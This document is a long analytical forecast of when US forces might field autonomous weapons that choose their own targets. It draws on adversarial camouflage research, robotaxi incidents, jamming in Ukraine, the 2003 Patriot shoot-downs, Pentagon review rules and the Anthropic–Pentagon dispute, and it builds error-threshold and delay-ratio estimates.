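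Camouflage that fools a detector in the laboratory may not work as well in the field. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) includes a small physical test with projected images and 3D-printed scenes, in which the detector missed every camouflaged vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its patterns in a driving simulator and on model cars at 1:24 scale. Tests on model cars leave out mud, glare and rain, which researchers know make a difference. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents patterns that people can wear against drone cameras, describes such camouflage as still "highly challenging" in the physical world.

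Attacks succeed less often against complete products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models sold in the United States against stickers designed to stop cars recognising road signs. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method worked (6.7 per cent), compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the methods. But those two worked every time, so an attacker who found one could rely on it.

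One reason for the failures is that the cars' software keeps a sign in memory from when it first detects it until the car has passed. To hide the sign, the sticker has to work every time the software looks. Suppose the software takes ten independent looks and the sticker fools it in 90 per cent of them. The chance of fooling all ten is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. Memory helps an attacker who wants the software to see something that isn't there. A pattern that works in only 10 per cent of looks has a 65 per cent chance of working at least once in ten.

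Weapon designers face the same trade-off. Software that classifies an object as a tank after a single sensor reading is hard to hide from, but it will also attack more buses that briefly looked like tanks. Requiring several matching readings prevents many of these mistaken attacks but makes hiding easier.

Reifschneider's tests on the drone boats, all of them digital, suggest that making software mislabel an object is harder than hiding the object from it. Patterned patches on the hull kept the software from noticing a boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made it label a hostile boat as harmless. For now, ordinary disguise and cut branches look like a bigger problem for weapons than calculated patterns, because an enemy can use them without knowing anything about the software.

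### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known field test of machine vision against people trying to fool it comes from DARPA's Squad X programme, which developed sensors and robots to help infantry notice anyone approaching. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. DARPA (2019) described experiments with Marines in the programme, so the test probably took place around that year.

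For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system so that engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind a stripped fir tree. The system missed them because they didn't look like the walking people it had been trained to recognise.

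The system detected none of the eight attempts, so by the exact form of the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true detection rate against such tricks is about 31 per cent. This limit is less precise than it looks, because some of the Marines worked in pairs and the attempts were therefore not all independent. The test is also weak evidence about current software. Scharre cautioned that it did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023, and a detector trained on millions of images would probably be better at spotting a somersaulting person.

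The explanation still holds that software performs worse on things that differ from its training data. Stein and colleagues measured the same effect in 2026, using branches instead of boxes. The Marines' speed also matters. Without technical help, they needed only a day to find methods that the software's six days of training had not covered.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

Self-driving cars do have a few opponents. In San Francisco in 2023, an anonymous anti-car group called Safe Street Rebel found that putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would immobilise the car until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who studied open-source driving software, told KQED that designers make such software very cautious because safety violations are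 so serious, so a car may stop when it could safely continue.

More than three years later, traffic cones still stop self-driving cars. A man in Denver has been blocking Waymo's cars with his Toyota, setting cones around them and throwing eggs at them. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cars treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police attribute about 30 incidents to the man since Waymo's service opened there in September. Prosecutors had not charged him by early December, and Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000.

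These incidents show that opponents can find a cheap, reliable trick without access to the software, and that a well-funded company may leave it unfixed for years. Waymo has little reason to hurry, because the tricks are rare and don't appear in crash rates, and making its cars less cautious around cones would endanger road workers.

The comparison stops there, because a robotaxi that meets something strange can usually stop, and stopping is nearly always safe. An exception appears in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), which reports that vandals left one passenger helpless inside a car. A weapon's equivalent of stopping is to hold its fire, which protects civilians but gives the enemy what it wanted. An army whose weapons keep holding fire will be tempted to make them less cautious, and then the enemy's tricks will lead to wrongful engagements. A few bored or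 angry people in Denver are also a poor proxy for an army with engineers, captured weapons and a strong reason to keep trying.

### Countermeasures and updates

Waymo's crash rate has fallen as its cars have driven further, because a fault that engineers fix usually stays fixed. A weapon's performance can fall even if the weapon doesn't change, because the enemy adapts. This happened to the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Patt added that a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks, according to Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post that quotes his statement.

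A Washington Post report in the Sun Journal supports the size of the fall in Excalibur's hit rate, but not its speed. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments, the rate dropped below 10 per cent over months, after which Ukraine stopped using the shells. Excalibur depends on a satellite signal and does not recognise anything, so weapons that use learned vision may not fail as suddenly.

A simple model shows how much the speed of updates matters. Suppose a weapon's hit rate is 70 per cent for two weeks, falls steadily to 6 per cent by the end of week six, and stays there until an update restores it.

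| Time between updates | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 62% |
| 6 weeks | 49% |
| 26 weeks | 16% |

The model assumes that every update works fully and that the enemy takes equally long to respond each time. Both assumptions are optimistic. Stein and colleagues prepared their detector for camouflage without photographing any new vehicles, which makes quick updates plausible, but they recovered less than half of the performance lost to camouflage.

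Fast updates also leave little time for testing. Ten drones would need a month of flying to complete 3,000 trials, and if Patt's two weeks are typical, the enemy would begin to adapt before the trials were finished.

Russia and Ukraine have adapted to each other several times over the Geran drone, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. In September 2026 Russia was about to fit Gerans with 20-element antennas that resist jamming, according to *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026). Such antennas can tune out signals from a jammer's direction, and more elements let them handle more jammers at once. A month later, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that some Gerans could navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, which makes jamming satellite navigation less useful.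 Meanwhile, Ukraine's leadership was setting new tasks for its jamming units as jet-powered Gerans got past its defences, according to *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026).

The reports on antennas and image navigation rely on one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, so they are not independent evidence. But the pattern fits what Thomas Withington, an analyst of electronic warfare, told Laichter and Moroziuk: "Any advantage you get is temporary." A forecaster can therefore learn little about how a weapon performs today from a good result in Ukraine six months ago, and a bad result may be just as out of date.

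### Comparing the weapon with a person under the same attack

Enemies deceived soldiers long before weapons used software. If a dummy tank fools a drone but would also have fooled a pilot, the drone's mistake is not a reason to keep the pilot. The fair human benchmark is therefore a person who faces the same tricks with the same sensors and the same time to decide.

People can do badly under those conditions. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of the operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. The experiment measured attention during long periods of monitoring, not resistance to deception, so it only partly supports the argument.

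The choice of conditions can even reverse the result, as when the weapon from the earlier example is compared with an imaginary operator who errs 1 per cent of the time in easy situations and 20 per cent in hard ones.

| | 2% of situations are hard | 60% of situations are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Human operator | 1.4% | 12.4% |

The weapon makes 28 per cent fewer errors than the operator in peacetime trials but 23 per cent more under attack. Waymo's comparison with human drivers corresponds to the peacetime trials, and nobody has published a comparison under attack for a weapon. Neither Stein and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how people performed on the same camouflage and stickers, although people would presumably have read the road signs without trouble.

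Averages also don't show how errors are distributed. Even if a weapon matches people on average, its errors are more likely to come in large groups. Human operators differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, but thousands of drones with the same software share the same weaknesses. An enemy who discovers a weakness can use it against all of them until the next update.

### How jamming increases the demand for autonomy

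Jamming makes remotely controlled weapons less useful, which gives armies a reason to field weapons that need no radio link. Suppose a remotely controlled drone hits its target in half of its attacks when the link holds and never when it fails. An autonomous drone hits the right target in 40 per cent of attacks and the wrong one in 15 per cent, with or without jamming. When there is no jamming, the remotely controlled drone is better on both counts. Once jamming cuts the link in more than 20 per cent of attacks, the autonomous drone hits the right target more often. At 70 per cent, it does so in 40 of every 100 attacks, compared with 15 for the remotely controlled drone. An army under pressure may then accept that the autonomous drone also hits the wrong target in 15 of every 100 attacks.

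Something like this seems to be happening over Kyiv. Ukraine has covered the city with one system that jams satellite navigation and another that jams radio control. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov wrote on 2 December 2026 that Russia was therefore shelling the capital practically "at random" with drones that guide themselves. Russian drone attacks on Kyiv that day killed at least nine people. Beskrestnov was probably describing drones that navigate without outside signals, not ones that choose their own targets, and it is unclear how accurate Russia wanted them to be. Still, jamming had evidently not stopped deadly attacks, and it had favoured the drones with the least human control.

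There are also signs that software is choosing targets. A Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and an analysis of the wreckage concluded that the drone had picked the target by itself, according to LB.ua. As with the V2U, the evidence comes from Ukraine. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said that their own American-made Bumblebee drones can recognise and attack a target with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

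Armies have other ways to escape jamming, though. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands and gives an enemy no signal to jam. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Terminal guidance also keeps working if the link is lost after a person has picked the target. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian article on how jamming is forcing AI drones into use, Valle (2026) found that people still flew the AI drones most of the way. Valle judged full autonomy possibly feasible but hardly desirable for the military.

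Jamming therefore creates the strongest demand for autonomous target selection where neither alternative works, such as when the range is too long for a cable or a person can't see the target before the link fails. The United States would face both problems in a war across the Pacific. A forecaster who thinks such a war is likely should expect the weapon sooner and its early error rate to be higher than the trials suggested.

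## Allowing for a different tolerance for error

Whether an army fields a weapon depends on both how many mistakes the weapon makes and how many the army will accept. In the jamming example, an army might accept 15 wrong targets in every 100 attacks because jamming had made its remotely controlled drones nearly useless. No city would let a robotaxi company operate with an error rate close to that. The delay in deploying self-driving cars depends partly on the public's standards for them, so a forecaster who applies that delay to weapons has to correct for armies' different standards.

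### The error threshold

Suppose that a correct attack gains 1 unit of value and a wrongful engagement costs L units. If a share p of attacks is wrong, the average value of an attack is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L).

This is above zero, so that using the weapon pays, only when

p < 1/(1 + L).

With L = 9, the error rate has to be below 10 per cent, and 29 error-free trials are enough to support that claim. With L = 999, the error rate has to be below 0.1 per cent, which takes about 3,000 error-free trials to support. Even with identical software, the first set of trials might take a morning and the second a month.

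The formula also lets us infer an army's tolerance for error from its decision to use a weapon. The autonomous drone in the jamming example hit the right target in 40 of every 100 attacks and the wrong one in 15. Using it is worthwhile only if 0.40 − 0.15 × L is above zero, so an army that uses it is acting as if the harm from a wrongful engagement is less than 2.7 times the gain from a correct hit.

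This threshold compares attacking with doing nothing, but there is often another way to do the job. Suppose a human operator makes errors at a rate q and can complete only a share c of attacks, because jamming stops the rest. The autonomous weapon, which completes all of them, is the better choice when

p < c × q + (1 − c) × 1/(1 + L).

Suppose L = 99 and the operator errs 0.2 per cent of the time. If the radio link always holds, the weapon has to match the operator's 0.2 per cent. If jamming stops 70 per cent of the operator's attacks, the weapon's acceptable error rate rises to 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 1% = 0.76%, nearly four times as high, although each mistake is as bad as before.

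On the road, a person can nearly always drive instead, so c is close to 1 and the software has to be at least as good as people. If no person could drive instead, the standard would be far looser. US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. If a ride is worth $20, L is about 650,000, and the simple threshold permits one death per 650,000 rides. At five miles a ride, that is one death per 3.3 million miles, about 25 times the American death rate.

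### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

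After one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped testing for nine months, left Arizona and sold the programme to Aurora in December 2020. The death was not the only reason for the sale, because the programme was also losing a great deal of money. None of the more than 6,000 other pedestrian deaths on American roads in 2018 caused a company to give up its business.

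Cruise's accident injured one person, who survived. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise denied this at first, but later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

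Intolerance of error does not explain all of this. Cruise might have survived the accident if regulators had trusted its account. Armed forces investigate their own accidents, often in secret, so a weapons programme is less likely to lose approval in this way, at least until a journalist or an ally finds out what happened.

Waymo has kept growing despite many embarrassing incidents. One of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica early in 2026, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*. The Austin school district had already counted about 20 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo had to issue a recall over the problem in December 2025, even though none of the cases had injured a child. For a robotaxi, a recall means new software. Waymo issued two more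 in May and June 2026, over flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

People in the industry complain that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless but accepts more than 35,000 deaths a year in crashes involving human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND quantified this argument in 2017. In nearly all of their scenarios, releasing cars that were only 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives over the long run than waiting for almost perfect ones.

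The complaint that the public demands perfection from self-driving cars was fairer in 2018 than it is now. If that were true, Waymo could not have expanded through three recalls in seven months. Waymo's low crash rate compared with human drivers probably helped, and neither Uber nor Cruise had a comparable record.

Streetsblog argues that the human standard is too low. It faults self-driving cars for blocking bike lanes and emergency vehicles, which crash statistics don't count, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. If the alternative in the formula is a train instead of a human driver, q is much smaller. People who disagree about whether the cars are safe enough may therefore agree about the crash rate and disagree only about what the cars should replace.

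### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The closest military counterpart to the Tempe crash occurred during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's friend-or-foe signal was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

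In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between the batteries and the rest of the air-defence network.

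Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. Two of its 11 targets were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. At that rate, using the system is worthwhile only if L is below 4.5. Such a value is not absurd, since a single Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

The threshold applies to the error rate per attack, because the gains and losses come from attacks. A manufacturer would prefer to quote the error rate per encounter, which is much lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between them. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in perhaps one encounter in a million.

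The Army kept Patriot, which had no good substitute against ballistic missiles, and the lesson drawn from the deaths was to involve people more. The same could happen to a new autonomous weapon. If its first serious mistake leads the Pentagon to require an operator's approval for each attack, the weapon will remain in service but no longer be autonomous.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017) concluded that the record of automated defences showed a need for safeguards against civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces and unintended escalation. Hall, who analysed autonomy for the Joint Staff, also noted that troops will not use a system they don't trust. Soldiers can therefore delay a weapon's use even after officials approve it.

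### Why war lowers the bar and raises it

Armies accept failures that would ruin a taxi company. Most of Ukraine's ordinary attack drones miss, yet its forces use hundreds of thousands of drones every month. Keeping people out of danger is also very valuable, and losing a drone doesn't lead to a large rescue operation. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the search for its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS.

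But a low price buys much more tolerance for misses than for wrongful engagements. Suppose a drone hits the right target in a share h of attacks and the wrong one in a share w, and costs k whatever happens, measured in units of a correct hit. Using it pays when

w < (h − k)/L.

If h = 40 per cent and L = 999, a drone that costs 0.3 units must hit the wrong target in fewer than 0.010 per cent of attacks. The limit rises to 0.039 per cent if the drone costs 0.01 units and to 0.040 per cent if it is free, so making an already cheap drone cheaper hardly raises the limit.

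The law of war limits how much harm an army may do to civilians for military gain. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions to check what they are attacking, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law sets no maximum error rate, so lawyers have to judge whether a particular weapon can be used lawfully in a particular place.

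The harm a mistake does also depends on who else is nearby. Hitting an ally's vehicle can damage a coalition, and hitting a neutral country's forces could widen the war. The values of L below are only illustrations, but they show how much the setting matters.

| Where the weapon searches | Assumed L | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front line that civilians have left | 9 | 10% | 29 |
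| A supply road with some civilian traffic | 99 | 1% | About 300 |
| A town, or an area with allied troops | 999 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Near the forces of a nuclear power outside the war | 99,999 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

An empty front line also has fewer things the weapon could wrongly attack, so an army in a hurry will probably start there. However, a purchase solely for deserted trenches would not meet the milestone for this forecast.

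CSIS's Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from its autonomous weapons while the United States deliberates. They want the military to experiment in its own exercises, where a mistake does little harm. That is sensible, but the lessons would come mostly from the easier cases in the table.

The Pentagon's recent plans emphasise speed and cost. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more than the United States does. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command may increase demand for autonomous weapons, but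 it can't reduce the damage that a wrongful engagement does to an alliance.

### The Pentagon's approval procedure

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

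At the development stage, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon is fielded, they need a full legal review and test results from realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

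The Directive sets no maximum error rate. In its definition of failure, the Department of Defense says the aim is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to avoid all risk by never attacking. The Directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. Its definition of an unintended engagement excludes civilian harm within the limits set by the law and the commander. An official count of unintended engagements could therefore be zero even if the weapon had killed bystanders.

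Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles and drones. In October 2026 Hegseth issued an order to speed up defences against drones, and a spokesperson said the task force in charge would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Many of those defences could reach the field without the senior review, but a weapon that hunts vehicles or people on land could not.

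Such a weapon could avoid the review only with a waiver, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant "in cases of urgent military need". An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. In a war with software updates every two weeks, officials would be under heavy pressure to call each change minor or to use the waiver.

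Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the review is. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or any that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly refused to discuss particular weapons that October. The forecaster therefore has no record of approval times to work from.

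The president signed the law on waiver notifications on 18 December 2025 as part of the wider defence act (AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). AGORA lists provisions on legal reviews in the same section. The updated Directive that the White House ordered in June 2026 could change the procedure again.

The Senate committee's draft from the same month would write the review into law. It would also require systems to allow human supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress enacts that wording, lawyers will have to decide how it applies to a weapon built to keep working after it loses contact with people. A strict interpretation could delay the milestone by years. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, the closest equivalent yet to the federal crash reports for cars, though the public might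 never see it. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that the systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fought publicly over who decides when AI is reliable enough for such weapons. They had been negotiating a $200 million contract. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* describes as effectively blacklisting it from government contracts.

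Anthropic said that "today's frontier AI models" were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians (quoted in Built In). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that AI could not make judgements as humans do (Tom's Hardware).

The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Bondar and Mande make a related argument that the government should own the software that directs drones, so that a chief executive's decision cannot affect it. A defence official also told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That may describe current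 practice, but the Directive's text does not require it.

Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). The government was likely to appeal, and Anthropic was contesting a separate designation in another court. The ruling was about retaliation, so it did not settle whether the models were reliable enough or whether a supplier may set limits.

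Meanwhile, the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy. Its June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. With limited exceptions, it also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

Better models could resolve Anthropic's objection about reliability, but the Pentagon's objection is about authority, which no test result would settle. The dispute probably has little effect on the date of the milestone, because a drone can recognise vehicles with a small, purpose-built vision network and the Pentagon has other suppliers. It would matter more if general-purpose models chose the targets for whole groups of drones.

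### Certification or human control

Many opponents of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" of every attack. Cummings proposed an alternative, "meaningful human certification", in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argued that human control is hard to define and often an illusion. A person who launches a missile from 4,000 miles away has little control over what happens when it arrives, and someone who watches the video until impact must decide under extreme time pressure.

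Her main example is from northern Iraq in 1994, when American fighter pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. Humans controlled every step, and one investigation identified 130 human errors.

Cummings would certify an attack at two levels. A senior person would decide beforehand whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions forces may attack it. Objective and rigorous tests would also have to show that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. Manufacturers would share the burden of proof and lose their legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents. She thought Tomahawk missiles already met the standard against buildings and other mapped targets. She argued that if software ever met the standard against moving targets, armies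 would be obliged to use it.

She also conceded the most serious objection, that nobody knew how to certify such software. Engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something, and she showed one failing to recognise vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side. Those examples are seven years old and are weak evidence about current software, but Waymo's recalls show that testers still miss faults.

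A certificate would also go out of date whenever the software or the enemy's countermeasures changed. Someone would have to issue it, and the Pentagon reviews its own weapons. Cummings wanted international standards, which she described as still to be determined. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and would be unlikely to accept a certificate from Pentagon officials.

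Requiring human approval for each attack can also prevent mistakes. An operator who sees one drone heading for a bus can stop identical drones from doing the same. Suppose the software chooses wrongly 1 per cent of the time. An operator who catches 80 per cent of those errors reduces the rate to 0.2 per cent. Proving that the software alone was that good would take about 1,500 trials without an error. An operator with a grainy picture and two seconds to decide might catch only 10 per cent of the errors, which leaves the rate at 0.9 per cent. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the software's mistake even though it had a minute to decide.

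Cummings's own argument therefore supports testing the operators too. There is a good case for keeping operators if they catch most of the software's errors under realistic conditions. Otherwise, their approval is mostly a formality.

American policy is already closer to certification than to human control, because the Directive requires approval of the weapon, not of each attack. But the policy does not include her standard of performing significantly better than people. Adopting that standard would delay the first weapon until someone had measured how well people choose targets under the same conditions. A law requiring human approval of every attack would rule out the milestone, however good the software became.

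## Putting the estimates together into a dated forecast

A law requiring a person to approve every attack would stop the United States from fielding an autonomous weapon, so a forecast needs a probability for "never" as well as dates. This forecast gives a 46 per cent chance that American forces will have such a weapon in numbers by October 2031, and a 24 per cent chance that they never will. Many of its inputs are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, and a forecaster who disagrees with one can replace it and repeat the arithmetic.

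### Three questions an outsider could settle

Forecasters have already tried a question of this kind, and it failed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) asked whether the military would admit, within a year, to using a drone that had identified and attacked a human target on its own. The question used the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon and required a statement from someone authorised to speak. In one scoring period in late 2021, the crowd's forecast ended at 0 per cent. An administrator later voided the main question.

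Its weakness was that official silence would have counted as a "no" even if the military had used such a drone. The background to the question mentioned the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that the United Nations had reported in Libya. It was unclear whether that drone had been flying autonomously or under manual control. A better question accepts several kinds of evidence, and states the closing date and the answer if no evidence appears. Three questions cover the main stages:

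- Link loss. Has any armed force used a weapon in combat that finished an attack on a target picked by a person, after losing its link to that person? Consistent reports from users and manufacturers are enough.
- Target selection. Have the US armed forces approved and fielded at least 200 weapons that use learned vision to choose vehicles or people on land, and that attack without an operator approving each target? A commander may limit the area and the types of target, but the weapons must work where they could meet things they must not attack. An official document, a contract or an auditor's report can settle the question. If none appears within a year of the closing date, the answer is no.
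- Mixed areas. Have US forces used such a weapon for at least a year in places where civilians and fighters mix, with published results showing no more wrongful engagements than people make under the same conditions?

The answer to the link-loss question has been yes since 2024, when Ukrainian units were using terminal guidance in combat. No public evidence supports a yes to either of the other two questions. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) found that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots.

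A yes on mixed areas requires a yes on target selection, so it cannot be more likely. An illustrative probability for mixed areas is 15 per cent by October 2035. The rest of the forecast covers target selection. It uses 200 as an illustrative value for "hundreds" and takes its definition from the 2023 Directive.

### Finding an announced date

The Pentagon has apparently never announced a date for fielding a weapon that selects its own targets, though it has published deadlines for other technology. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to field drones in every division by the end of 2026, according to Task & Purpose, but a division can comply with drones that soldiers fly by hand. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force* gives 2027 as the target for AI-driven command and control at division headquarters and above.

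An Army memo of 1 October 2026 comes closer to a fielding date. It lists "autonomous fires" among the Army's priorities for this fiscal year, which ends on 30 September 2027 (Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). "Fires" is the military term for attacks with weapons such as artillery and missiles. Making them a priority for the year doesn't mean such weapons will be fielded by then. The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is planned for late 2027 (Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), but the command is an organisation, so that date doesn't show when weapons will be ready.

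The best substitute is the deadline of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work with less than two years to deliver. Defense One (2026) reported that the group had shifted its attention from hardware to software, including "orchestration tools for autonomy". That makes its deadline more relevant to target selection than Replicator's was. But nobody has said publicly that the group's drones will choose their own targets, so treating the deadline as a promise that they will is generous.

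With an illustrative start on 1 October 2025 and an interval of two years, the forecast date is

1 October 2025 + 2 years × delay ratio.

The forecast date depends heavily on which announcement is used. A delay ratio of 1.9 gives July 2029 for the announcement used here. Applying the same ratio to the one-year wait for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026, gives August 2028, even though both promises fall due at about the same time. The longer interval is safer to use because delay ratios for short predictions are unstable.

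### Turning delay ratios into probabilities

The spread of ratios comes from the car predictions. By 5 December 2026 about 0.6 of the two years had passed with no sign of the weapon. The truck prediction that came true after 0.6 of its predicted wait is therefore no longer a useful guide and drops out. Among the other ten predictions, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still unfulfilled after 1.8 times the predicted wait is

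9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 ≈ 0.56,

so about 44 per cent had come true by then. Stopping the multiplication earlier gives 10 per cent by a ratio of 1.0 and about 32 per cent by 1.5. No prediction in that record came true at a higher ratio than 1.8, so the chances for longer waits are guesses.

| Delay ratio | Date | Chance by that date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2027 | 10% | Car record |
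| 1.5 | October 2028 | 30% | Car record, rounded |
| 2.0 | October 2029 | 45% | Car record, rounded |
| 3.0 | October 2031 | 55% | Illustrative |
| 5.0 | October 2035 | 70% | Illustrative |
| Above 5.0 | Eventually | 80% | Illustrative |
| None | Never in this form | 20% | Illustrative |

"Never in this form" covers programmes that end without a product and programmes that field a weapon but still require an operator to approve each target. Only one of the ten car predictions, Cruise's, certainly belongs in this group. The table uses twice that share because armies have substitutes for autonomous weapons, such as terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables.

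### Adjusting for the battlefield

The car record already includes the ordinary delays of building and testing software that has to work around the public. Each adjustment should therefore cover only what is different about weapons. The sizes of the adjustments below are illustrative.

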